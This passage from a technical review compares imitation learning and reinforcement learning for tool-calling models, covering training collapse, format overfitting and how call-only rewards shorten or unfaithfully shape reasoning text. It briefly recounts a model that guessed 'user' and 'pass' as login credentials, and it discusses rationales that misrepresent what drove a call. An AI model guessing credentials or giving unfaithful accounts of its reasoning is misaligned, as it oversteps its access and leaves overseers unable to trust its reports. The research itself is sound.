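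Tool training can still help newer models. On ACEBench, reinforcement learning on 6,000 examples raised Qwen3-4B's overall score from 65.4% to 77.5%. The team's first version, trained on 2,600 examples, scored 66.0%.

On BFCL, most of the remaining room for improvement is in multi-turn tasks. With the stronger prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 84.8% on single-turn requests after reinforcement learning, compared with 84.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model of 2025. On multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 39.4% and Claude scored 61.4%.

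## Training over many steps: collapse, and mixing imitation with reinforcement

Multi-turn tasks leave the most room for improvement, but reinforcement learning can also fail completely on them. Qian's and Zhang's teams train the model on single calls, with each prompt already containing the teacher's earlier calls and the model adding the next one. To learn to finish a long task, a model has to make every call itself and continue after its own mistakes.

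### Why long tasks are harder

Complete success becomes rare as the number of calls grows. The AI company Reflection trained its 501-billion-parameter model on multi-turn tool tasks that took about 30 calls on average, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model that gets each call right 90% of the time and can't repair an error would get all 30 right in about 4% of its attempts. With eight rollouts per prompt and a reward only for complete success, 71% of the groups would contain no success, and those groups would provide no training signal for GRPO.

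In a long rollout, a single advantage also applies to more text. A rollout with 29 correct calls and one wrong argument scores the same as one that failed from the start. More rollouts would help average out these errors in assigning credit, but long rollouts are slow. In Reflection's main reinforcement learning run, which also covered programming and mathematics, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour.

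A single bad token can also ruin a long rollout. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally picks a very unlikely one. Most such tokens do no harm, but a stray tag inside a call can make the call unreadable. If each token has a one in 100,000 chance of being ruinous, 0.1% of 100-token calls will be spoiled, but 39% of 50,000-token rollouts will be.

Reflection's team reduces this risk with nucleus sampling, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. During training, the software has to compute probabilities over the same restricted set, because otherwise the update would also act on tokens the model could not have chosen. The team credits this correction to DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier open model.

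### A collapse in two small models

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such failures in tool use. (Its first author is not the Hao who led *FunReason*.) The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 multi-turn BFCL tasks and tested them on the rest. Each rollout could run for up to 30 turns and earned a reward of 1 if it passed both of BFCL's multi-turn checks, and 0 otherwise.

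After 300 steps of GRPO without prior SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score had fallen from 3.5% to 0%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 12.5% to 1.5%. The team tested each model at the end of training. Some runs had done better partway through, so saving intermediate versions could have preserved a better model.

To find out what had gone wrong, Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states based on control tokens, which mark the structure of the text. One token opens a call, another closes it, and a third ends the model's turn.

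| State | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A valid call between matching tags, with nothing stray inside |
| Healthy response | Ordinary text for the user, with no call tags |
| Text pollution | Text or calls with missing or misplaced tags |
| Collapse | Control tokens with no content, such as a tag that opens a call followed at once by the end of the turn |

Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls separate from ordinary text. Then fragments of call tags began to appear in its replies to the user, and eventually it wrote almost only the empty sequence shown in the last row. The team concludes that reinforcement learning had raised the probability of certain control tokens until they replaced the content of the calls.

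That doesn't fully explain the collapse, because an empty call earns no reward and it isn't obvious why training would favor one. The model's failure to recover is easier to explain. Once all eight rollouts in a group are empty, only the KL penalty still pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior, and the team had set it very low, at 0.0001.

### One skill, two call formats

The collapsed model could still call tools in a format it hadn't been trained on. Hao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on part of ACEBench in two formats: Qwen's own, which they had used in training, and the one ACEBench prescribes, which was new to the model. After GRPO, the model scored 0% in Qwen's format but 24.75% in ACEBench's, close to the 26% it had scored before training. GRPO had therefore left most of the original skill intact.

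SFT had the opposite effect. The fine-tuned model scored 24.1% in the familiar format and 0% in the new one. It had learned the training format so thoroughly that it couldn't follow instructions to use another. A format mismatch also explains the drop on ACEBench that *STAR* reports after SFT on calls alone. The training calls were in JSON, but ACEBench requires Python-style calls.

Including a teacher's rationales in the training prevented that drop. The SFT data that Hao's team used contained no rationales. Training on rationales may therefore protect a model from this kind of overfitting, even if the rationales are unfaithful.

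Larger models can also depend on a familiar set-up. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports tests of a 120-billion-parameter model on programming tasks under several harnesses, which are programs that present the tools and run the calls. After an experimental round of SFT, the model solved 71.3% of tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark under the OpenHands harness, but between 48.4% and 59.8% under five others. When NVIDIA's team added training on varied software data before SFT, including traces from many harnesses, the other five scores rose by 8.6 points on average, while the OpenHands score hardly changed. Harnesses differ in more than call format, so format may account for only part of these gaps.

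### Adding correct solutions to reinforcement learning

Hao and colleagues tried three ways to combine SFT with reinforcement learning. The simplest is to run SFT first and reinforcement learning second. The other two are to alternate between them, or to put correct solutions into the groups of rollouts that GRPO compares.

To alternate between GRPO and SFT, they ran GRPO for 50 steps and collected every task on which all rollouts had failed. They then fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to those tasks and returned to GRPO, with later rounds of up to 150 steps. The model learns nothing under GRPO from tasks that every rollout fails, so they used SFT for those. The schedule follows ReLIFT, an earlier method for reasoning problems.

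A second version of this method added written reflections, in which GPT-5-mini read the student's rollouts alongside the correct calls and explained what had gone wrong. In one case, a user asked for a tweet but gave no login details. The student tried to post anyway, then guessed "user" and "pass" as the credentials. The reflection explained that it should have asked the user for them. The student then trained on both the reflections and the correct solutions.

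The team put a correct solution into a group by replacing one of the eight rollouts with it. They also tried giving the model a hint for two of the eight rollouts, then removing the hint from the prompt before the update. The table gives all results in percent. The ACEBench scores are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | BFCL multi-turn, Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL multi-turn, Qwen3-1.7B | ACEBench, new format | ACEBench, familiar format |
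|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| GRPO | 0 | 1.5 | 24.75 | 0 |
| SFT | 16.75 | 20.0 | 0 | 24.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO with a correct solution in the group | 1.5 | 0 | 25.75 | 23.2 |
| GRPO with hints | 0 | 0.75 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Alternating, failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 | 8.75 | 21.6 |
| Alternating, failed tasks and reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 | 12.0 | 25.8 |

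Alternating gave the best BFCL scores for both models. Reflections raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 5.75 points but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's by 3.75. Multi-turn scores can vary by about 3 points between random seeds, so it isn't clear that reflections help in general. When they do, part of the benefit may be due to information from GPT-5-mini that the other methods didn't use.

On ACEBench, every trained model scored below the untrained one in both formats, so the gains on BFCL didn't carry over to unfamiliar tools and requests. A training set of 300 tasks may be too narrow, and the team lists the small amount of data as a limitation.

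### When SFT doesn't prevent collapse

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT prevented the collapse, but the GRPO stage that followed added only half a point on BFCL. For Qwen3-1.7B, SFT followed by GRPO ended at 0%.

Hao and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to a format mismatch. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before it acts. To turn this off during reinforcement learning, the team inserted an empty reasoning block before each action, but the SFT examples had no such block. The model therefore had to continue from text unlike anything in its SFT data. At first it did better than the model trained with GRPO alone, and then it collapsed. This result is evidence for keeping the format consistent more than evidence against SFT. It also does not show how Qwen3 would have done with reasoning on, which is how many people use such models.

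*Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) reports another collapse after SFT. Xu and Wang trained a model to use a calculator to solve Countdown puzzles, which require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. After SFT, the model solved 35.8% of 1,024 new puzzles on a single attempt. GRPO raised this to 44.8%, but after about 30 steps both the reward and calculator use collapsed. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, ran for 100 steps and reached 66.0%.

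DAPO discarded 60.7% of the groups in that run. Xu and Wang think GRPO became unstable because it kept such groups and divided by the unreliable spread of rewards within each group. But DAPO also divides by this spread, so the division can't be the whole cause. The two runs also had very different clipping limits, which might explain some of the difference in stability.

### Why a correct solution can destabilize a group

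When a model rarely succeeds, adding a correct solution to each group seems a natural remedy. If all seven of the model's own rollouts fail, the correct solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.

However, this update pushes the model strongly toward text it would rarely write and away from everything it wrote. Hao and colleagues found that the KL divergence rose much further than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and they suspect that these rapid shifts caused the instability.

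Their version was also simpler than LUFFY, the method that inspired it. LUFFY adjusts the weight of tokens that the student finds unlikely, and they left that adjustment out to compare the methods on equal terms. *STAR* tested LUFFY on Qwen3-0.6B, rewarding single responses instead of whole tasks. The ACEBench score rose from 27.2% to 44.4%, so a teacher's rollouts can help in some conditions. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether LUFFY's adjustment would prevent collapse on long tasks.

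### Letting a teacher score the student's attempts

A teacher can also guide a student without writing any of the training text. In *on-policy distillation*, the student makes its own attempt, and the teacher model computes how probable it would have found each token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the advantage of each token as

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

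Here *y*ₜ is the token the student generated and *c*ₜ is all the text before it. The teacher assigns this token probability π_T, and the student assigns it π_S. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero.

Suppose the student calls a weather tool with the location "San Francisco, GA". If the student gave "GA" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 1%, that token has an advantage of −4.5, while the correct tokens around it have advantages near zero. GRPO would give every token in the rollout the same advantage. On-policy distillation also trains the student on its own text, including its mistakes, which ordinary SFT never does.

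The method needs no reference calls and no program to check the result. But it assumes the teacher is right, so if the teacher also favors a wrong state or an unnecessary call, the student will learn that too. Training can also become unstable because a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability gets a very large negative advantage. In the second of two distillation stages, NVIDIA's team replaced the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, which kept any advantage from falling below about −0.22.

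*STAR* describes a related method in which the teacher writes the text, but the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position. Unlike ordinary SFT, this shows the student which other tokens would have been reasonable. The table compares training Qwen3-0.6B this way with training it by SFT on the same teacher's rationales and calls, both followed by the same reinforcement learning.

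| First stage | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | ACEBench, Normal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on rationales and calls | 50.41 | 6.13 | 38.9 |
| Learning from the teacher's probabilities | 51.70 | 7.00 | 53.0 |

Most of the benefit is on ACEBench, where the call format is unfamiliar. The paper attributes this to less memorization and to more varied attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

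### What developers of larger models do

Recent technical reports on open models describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning, often with on-policy distillation as well. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's team had language models act out tool-use conversations, much as ToolACE's makers did. The team then removed any conversation in which another model judged that a participant had acted inconsistently with its goals.

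The team then used reinforcement learning on 690 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings, and about 1,000 banking tasks, along with mathematics, programming and other work. For the office and banking tasks, a program ran the model's calls and compared the resulting database with the correct one. The team left out tasks that the model always solved after SFT, and moved from easier tasks to harder ones. These steps reduce the number of groups with equal rewards.

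By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and then combining them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Each goes through SFT and then GRPO, and a single model learns from all of them by on-policy distillation. The Nemotron 3.5 Super and Beam teams also combine specialists this way. Distillation then passes on what these teachers learned through reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses a different order, with on-policy distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning.

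Developers also separate long tasks from short ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses a separate reinforcement learning stage for software engineering, because those rollouts are much slower and would delay the others. The team trained Nemotron 3.5 Super's agent specialist only on complete tasks, not on single-step exercises.

Some training rules penalize malformed output directly. For Nemotron 3.5 Super's video specialist, a response without exactly one properly closed reasoning block gets an advantage of −5, even if its answer is right. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on tool tasks of up to 200 turns, where a turn that breaks off before it is closed gets an advantage of −0.1 or lower, however well the rest of the rollout went. Both rules might prevent the kind of drift that Hao's team observed.

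The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a stricter reward for general tool use, with no partial credit. The tasks drew on 1,107 tools. In half of the cases, the model saw every tool's full description, and in the other half it saw three general tools for listing, describing and calling the rest. Learning both may make a model less dependent on one format.

Reflection's SFT data came partly from its own earlier models and partly from public traces. Some of the public traces had no reasoning, so the team added rationales afterwards and had a model check that they were consistent with the calls. At least one large model released in late 2026 was therefore trained partly on post-hoc rationales.

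Reinforcement learning on long tasks can improve these models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), training on simulated multi-turn tool tasks raised the model's score from 48 to 56 on 500 public tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. With further training, the model met more of each task's requirements, but its official score stopped rising because a task counts only if its score is above a set threshold.

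### Why SFT still comes first

Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but they tested only single-turn requests. They also started from an instruction-tuned model, which may already have learned to write tool calls. A laboratory that builds its own model starts from an earlier stage. Reflection's team uses a short round of SFT to teach response formats and tool-call syntax, then relies on reinforcement learning for most of the improvement.

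Occasional successes also matter more on long tasks. In the 30-call example, if SFT raised the model's accuracy on each call from 80% to 90%, the share of groups with at least one success would rise from 1% to 29%.

SFT can also give a model a wider range of approaches to try. In *AdaTooler-V*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on a larger model's rationales for using image and video tools so that it would start with varied reasoning patterns. They then used reinforcement learning to move it beyond "rigid pattern-matching".

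It is harder to decide when to stop SFT. In every area tested in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a model that switched to reinforcement learning after about three passes over the SFT data matched or beat one that continued SFT for about five. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* adds that very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

Both stages can also weaken abilities that the training data doesn't cover. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) explores a way to reduce this loss. It first trains a copy of a model with SFT, or with SFT and reinforcement learning. It then trains the original model by on-policy distillation, with the trained copy as the teacher. This is meant to let the original model learn the new skill from its own attempts while keeping more of its general abilities.

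## What happens to the reasoning text when only the call is rewarded

GRPO updates every token in a rollout, so a reward that checks only the call still changes the reasoning text. Over many groups of attempts, training favors reasoning text that makes a correct call more likely.

### When the reward favors one rationale over another

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, describe an idealized version of this kind of training with one equation. Let *p*(τ) be the probability of a complete rollout τ, *R*(τ) its reward, and *A* the average reward of all the model's rollouts for the same request. Over training time *t*,

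$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt} = \big(R(\tau) - A\big)\,p(\tau)$$

A rollout becomes more probable if it earns more than the average. Adding up this equation over all the rollouts that begin with the same rationale, *z*, gives

$$\frac{dp(z)}{dt} = \big(Q(z) - A\big)\,p(z)$$

Here *Q*(*z*) is the average reward of the calls that follow that rationale. Its wording matters only through those calls.

Suppose the model writes one of two rationales for the San Francisco request, each half the time. The first includes the "City, State" format and is followed by a correct call 75% of the time. The second includes only the choice of the weather tool and is followed by a correct call 25% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so training makes the first rationale more likely and the second less likely. If both led to correct calls equally often, training would favor neither, even if one were much better written.

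Rewarding only the call does not favor faithful rationales over unfaithful ones. Suppose a model writes `unit="fahrenheit"` because nearly every example it has seen does. Its rationale might give that reason, which is faithful, or it might say that fahrenheit is customary in San Francisco, which is not. Both rationales precede the same call and earn the same reward. If the city is Sydney, the call is wrong after either rationale, so the rewards are still equal.

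Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar mathematics. They divide reasoning into sound and unsound. If a share *p* of the model's rollouts contains sound reasoning, the expected GRPO advantage of those rollouts, in a large group, is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

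Here α is the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β is the chance after unsound reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The team assumes that α is larger than β. If so, GRPO makes sound reasoning more common even though no one grades the reasoning. As evidence, the team used a language model to check a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model more often produced both sound reasoning and a right answer.

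The disagreement depends on the gap between α, the probability of a correct answer after correct reasoning, and β, the probability of one after incorrect reasoning. The gap should be wide in a hard mathematics problem, where a right answer is difficult to reach by accident. A request for the weather in "Austin, TX, in fahrenheit" contains everything the call needs, and a competent model will probably get it right after almost any text. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap. On simple function calls, β could just as well rise, as the model learns to make the correct call whatever it has written first.

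*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives an example of reasoning that disappears as training continues. It treats thinking as an action that brings no reward and changes nothing outside the model. Training favors thinking only if the current model would get more reward with it than without it. In the paper's toy problem, an agent has to walk to a goal, and it starts with bad habits in one state of mind and good habits in another. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch to the better state of mind and then walk. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without thinking.

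In that problem, thinking lowers the return because a delayed reward counts for less. The tool-calling teams use GRPO without such a discount, so a useless rationale doesn't directly reduce the reward. Training can still change the rationale indirectly. The GRPO objective divides each rollout's update by its number of tokens, so each token in a short correct rollout gets a larger update than one in a long correct rollout. This favors short text after successes, but it also penalizes each token of long text less after failures, so the net effect on length could go either way. And because the same weights produce every rollout, training on one request can change the wording of rationales for another.

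SFT trains the model to match the wording and length of the teacher's reasoning. A call-level reward scores only the call, so the reasoning text can shorten or drift where this doesn't affect the call.

### Shorter rationales

Rationales got shorter in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The table gives the average rationale length in tokens over 3,475 BFCL items.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Binary reward | Graded reward |
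|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 119 | 178 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 245 | 377 | 143 | 147 |

SFT on GPT-4o's rationales made the reasoning text about 50% longer. Reinforcement learning shortened it by roughly a fifth for Llama and two fifths for Qwen.

The prompt in these tests includes an instruction to name the chosen function and then analyze the value of each parameter. But the format check only requires one block of reasoning followed by one block for the call, with no other text, so a model can skip the parameter analysis without losing reward if the call is right. Some of the shortening may also come from refusals. Both rewards made the models decline more of the irrelevance items, and explaining that no tool fits probably takes fewer words than working out several arguments.

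Zhang and colleagues saw less change. Their 7B model's responses stayed about the same length throughout training, while the 14B model's gradually shortened to a similar length. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, by contrast, responses often grow. The team suggests that a certain length is enough for an accurate call. The measurements cover the whole response, including the call, so small changes in the rationale might not be visible.

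In multi-turn tasks, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that output became shorter during training in all eight environments they examined, which included puzzles, navigation and visual tasks. *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model tended to leave its reasoning tags empty unless it received a separate reward for the richness of its thoughts. A format check that tests only for the tags would accept this output.

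*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for models that read several candidate answers and produce a final one. During reinforcement learning, their reasoning got shorter until they often just copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from the instructions. Models trained to answer without reasoning were only slightly less accurate. The paper's explanation is that the models needed little reasoning once they had the candidate answers. This is the case where *Q*(*z*) is nearly the same for every rationale.

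Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in a model that can zoom in on images and run code. They made three sets of SFT traces, in which each tool-using trace had one call, two or three calls, or at least four calls. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, then trained every copy with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer. The reasoning before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens in the copy fine-tuned on the set with at least four calls, and from 306 to 391 tokens in the copy fine-tuned on the set with two or three.

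But these averages cover only rollouts that still used a tool, and few did. The copy trained on the longest chains used a tool on 50.6% of benchmark questions after SFT and on 5.4% after reinforcement learning. The reasoning may have grown longer, or the model may have stopped calling tools in rollouts with short reasoning, which would remove them from the average.

Either way, the result fits the equation, which reinforces whatever leads to success. After SFT, this copy answered 43.5% of questions correctly with tools and 63.5% without them. Calling tools was hurting it, and reinforcement learning removed most of the calls. Hu and colleagues then filtered the SFT data to keep only the traces with the most reasoning before each call. This left about a quarter of the original text, which they repeated to keep the total amount of training similar. The model trained on this data did better after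 reinforcement learning on all five benchmarks. Longer reasoning seems to have helped on these tasks, where the model has to decide whether a tool is worth using.

### Paying for longer reasoning

Qian and colleagues tried to reverse the shortening by adding a reward for length to their graded reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \min\left(\frac{L}{512},\,1\right)$$

*L* is the length of the rationale. The untrained models rarely wrote more than half the target of 512. In a second, "dynamic" version, the target doubled during training. Rationales generally became longer, especially in the Qwen models, but accuracy mostly fell. The table gives overall BFCL scores in percent.

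| Model | No length reward | Fixed target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20 | 33.23 | 28.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98 | 48.89 | 48.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10 | 44.98 | 43.15 |

With the fixed target, much of the smallest model's loss came from calling tools when none fitted the request. Its irrelevance score dropped from 56.44% to 4.52%. If its accuracy on the live irrelevance items fell by as much, those items account for about 20 of the 25 points it lost on live requests. The rising target did broader damage, also cutting accuracy on non-live calls from 77.96% to 53.23%.

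Qian and colleagues suggest that the extra text led to overthinking. GRPO's reward scaling may also have contributed. Once the model makes the correct call in every rollout for a request, only the length reward distinguishes the rollouts. For example, if four correct rollouts have rationales of length 100, 120, 140 and 160, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whereas they would all be zero without the length reward. The longest rationale's advantage is larger than the 1.24 that the only correct call received in the earlier group of four.

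Shorter reasoning can even make calls more accurate. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) limited how much untrained models could write before calling a tool on 200 BFCL items that offer several tools. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 44% right with no reasoning, 64% with 32 tokens and 25% with 256. All three models tested did best with 32 tokens. A fixed template with only the function's name and key arguments did about as well as 32 tokens of free text, and it stopped the model from inventing functions.

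The Qwen model didn't stop by itself and filled whatever budget it had, so the 25% reflects forced rambling more than careful thought. Still, the experiment gives reason not to treat the shorter rationales in Cheng's tests as a loss, because a rationale may be more useful without forty words of padding.

### Whether the rationales help another model

Cheng and colleagues gave the rationale to a second model, the student, and scored usefulness as the change in the student's success rate. A score of −0.20 means that the rationale lowered that rate by 20 percentage points. The student was a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra training to follow its reasoning faithfully. The table gives the average scores on BFCL.

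| Rationales from | Untrained | SFT | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all items | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all items | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| – non-live | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| – live | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| – irrelevance | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all items | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
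| – non-live | −0.42 | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| – live | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| – irrelevance | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

By overall score, reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-3B's rationales much less useful, made Llama's somewhat more useful, and left the smallest model's about as useful as before.

With both 3B models, reinforcement learning produced rationales that helped the student decline irrelevant requests, while SFT's rationales made it worse at this. On requests that needed a call, SFT's rationales did the least harm. SFT also did better on ACEBench's "atom" items, where its scores for all three models were between −0.42 and −0.45, compared with −0.68 to −0.74 for reinforcement learning. The main exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B on BFCL, where the graded reward produced the most useful rationales for making calls.

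Nearly all the scores for making calls are negative, even before training, probably because the student was better at the task than the models whose rationales it read. A rationale can't lower a success rate below zero, so a score of −0.60 means that the student succeeded on at least 60% of non-live requests without one. Qwen2.5-3B got about 30% of them right. When a weaker model's reasoning leads to a wrong call, a student that follows it will make a wrong call too. A negative score therefore doesn't show that the rationale hurt the model that wrote it.

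The number of wrong calls doesn't fully explain the lower rationale scores, however. Qwen2.5-3B was about as accurate on non-live requests before training with the binary reward as after (30.50% and 31.69%), yet its rationale score fell from −0.21 to −0.57. The kind of mistake it made may have changed. If the untrained model chose the right tool but got an argument wrong, its rationale could still help the student. After training, the model may more often have wrongly concluded that no tool fit, and a rationale like that would usually lead the student to refuse. The better scores on irrelevance items are consistent with this, but Cheng and colleagues don't break down the errors.

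Llama-3.2-3B gives the clearest evidence that a model's calls can become more accurate without its rationales becoming more useful to the student. With the graded reward, it got 68.13% of non-live calls right, compared with 60.19% after SFT and 40.50% before training. But its rationales scored −0.43, far below the −0.08 for SFT and no better than the −0.42 for the untrained model.

The rationales may or may not have been useful to Llama itself. A model may need only a terse reminder that another model can't interpret. GPT-4o's style of spelling out each step, which SFT teaches, is easier for another model to follow. The team also used only one student model. Changing the sampling settings hardly altered which rationales scored well, but a different student might have ranked the training methods differently. Cheng and colleagues didn't score the rationales of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model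 they trained.

### What readers thought

Cheng and colleagues had eight people each rate Llama-3.2-3B's rationales on five tasks, apparently on a five-point scale. They didn't include the SFT model in this evaluation.

| Quality | Untrained | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.15 | 2.73 | 3.30 |
| Interpretability | 2.88 | 2.58 | 2.90 |
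| Faithfulness | 2.78 | 2.28 | 2.65 |

Reasoning from the model trained with the binary reward was rated lowest on every quality. The model trained with the graded reward scored slightly higher than the untrained model on three qualities and slightly lower on faithfulness. Each average covers 40 ratings, so the faithfulness difference is equivalent to lowering five ratings by one point each. The team reports significance tests only for comparisons with its own method, which also rewards the reasoning.

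For Llama, the binary reward gave rationales that were more useful to the student model (−0.12 against −0.18), but in these ratings people preferred those from the graded reward. Length doesn't explain the preference, since the graded reward's rationales were a little shorter. The difference may arise because five tasks are too few to represent a benchmark of thousands, or because people and small models need different things from a rationale.

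### Before and after training on other tasks

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements on a wider range of tasks, though without tools. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, rewarding only the final answer, and scored its reasoning before and after training.

One of their measures, sufficiency, is close to usefulness. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini then predicts the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. If the two predictions agree, the reasoning was complete enough to stand alone. The other measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning short at successive points and measures how far the probability of the model's answer at each point differs from its probability after the full reasoning. A score near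 zero means the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began.

Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Each measure's value before training also predicted its value afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.62 for sufficiency and 0.40 for causal importance. We would expect this from the derivation, because the reward can select for reasoning only if the reasoning already affects the answer. Otherwise, training can raise accuracy while sufficiency and causal importance fall.

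A small amount of SFT changed this. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model on explanations from o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, with the final answers removed. Without this step, sufficiency ended below 0.1. With 64 explanations it reached about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, and with 512 about 0.75. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Copying a teacher can give a model reasoning that affects its answers, and rewarding correct answers can then help preserve it. None of the tool-calling studies has tested whether the same is true of function calls.

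Reasoning can also get worse while remaining long and varied. Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for when a model writes fluent reasoning that would suit almost any request. To detect it, they take a piece of reasoning and compute its probability under the model after each prompt in a batch. If the reasoning depends on its own prompt, that prompt should usually give the highest probability. With complete collapse, it would do so only by chance, or 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64 prompts. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the share of reasoning matched to the correct prompt began to fall well before task performance did.

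They attribute the problem to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. Those rewards give little information about which text is better, while the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output still apply at full strength. When the team sorted prompts by the spread of their rewards, the reward's influence on training grew with the spread, while the influence of the other two terms stayed constant. Leaving out prompts with little spread raised the success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9% in one set-up.

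This explanation applies less well to single function calls, because Qian and colleagues used no KL penalty, and Zhang and colleagues used a very small one and no bonus for variety. It is also unclear why a KL penalty would produce generic text, since it pulls the model toward its starting version, whose reasoning did depend on the prompt. Still, the test would be easy to run on a tool-calling model, and it would detect rationales such as "the weather tool is the right choice for this", which fit any request about the weather.

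*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a related trend in models that work with images, whose reasoning often became less faithful during reinforcement learning, even on unaltered inputs.

### Training without a required rationale

If the reasoning didn't improve the call, a developer could drop it and save computation. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the binary reward twice, once with their usual requirement that a block of reasoning come before the call and once without it.

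| BFCL score | Reasoning required | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 89.25 | 87.63 |
| Live | 80.38 | 76.24 |
| Average | 84.82 | 81.94 |

The loss on live requests is 4.14 points, or nearly 60 requests. It is larger than the gap the same team found between SFT and reinforcement learning, and it falls mostly on the messier requests that users contributed, which should require more reasoning. This is the best evidence from the tool-calling studies that rationales still contribute to the call when only the call is rewarded.

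This result is stronger evidence about the effect of having a rationale than about the effect of what the rationale contains. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the second model reasoned anyway, or what it wrote when it did. Each score comes from a single training run. Reasoning might help because it works out the call's arguments, or because it repeats the relevant part of the tool's description just before the call. A rationale that only repeated the description could improve accuracy without explaining any of the model's choices.

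If reasoning makes correct calls more likely, training should have favored it even without a rule requiring it. Hanna and Corrado suggest why it didn't in their analysis of how much the outcome depends on the starting point. Reinforcement learning can only select among things the model already does, so a model that seldom reasons before a call produces few examples of reasoning to reinforce. The required block supplies one on every request.

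The benefit of reasoning should still vary with the task, as it did for Yu and colleagues, who trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with low scores on both measures, the models that reasoned did about 5 points worse than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they did 18 points better.

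## Whether the reasoning text reflects the basis of the call

A rationale can make a call more accurate and still misrepresent what determined it. To check, researchers can edit the rationale and see whether the call changes, or edit the request and see whether the rationale explains any change in the call. They can also examine the model's internal states for signs that it chose the call before the rationale began. Most published results come from question answering, where a model reasons and then gives an answer. The few studies of function calls test models that are already trained, so they don't compare training by imitating a teacher with training by rewarding correct calls.

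### Editing the rationale

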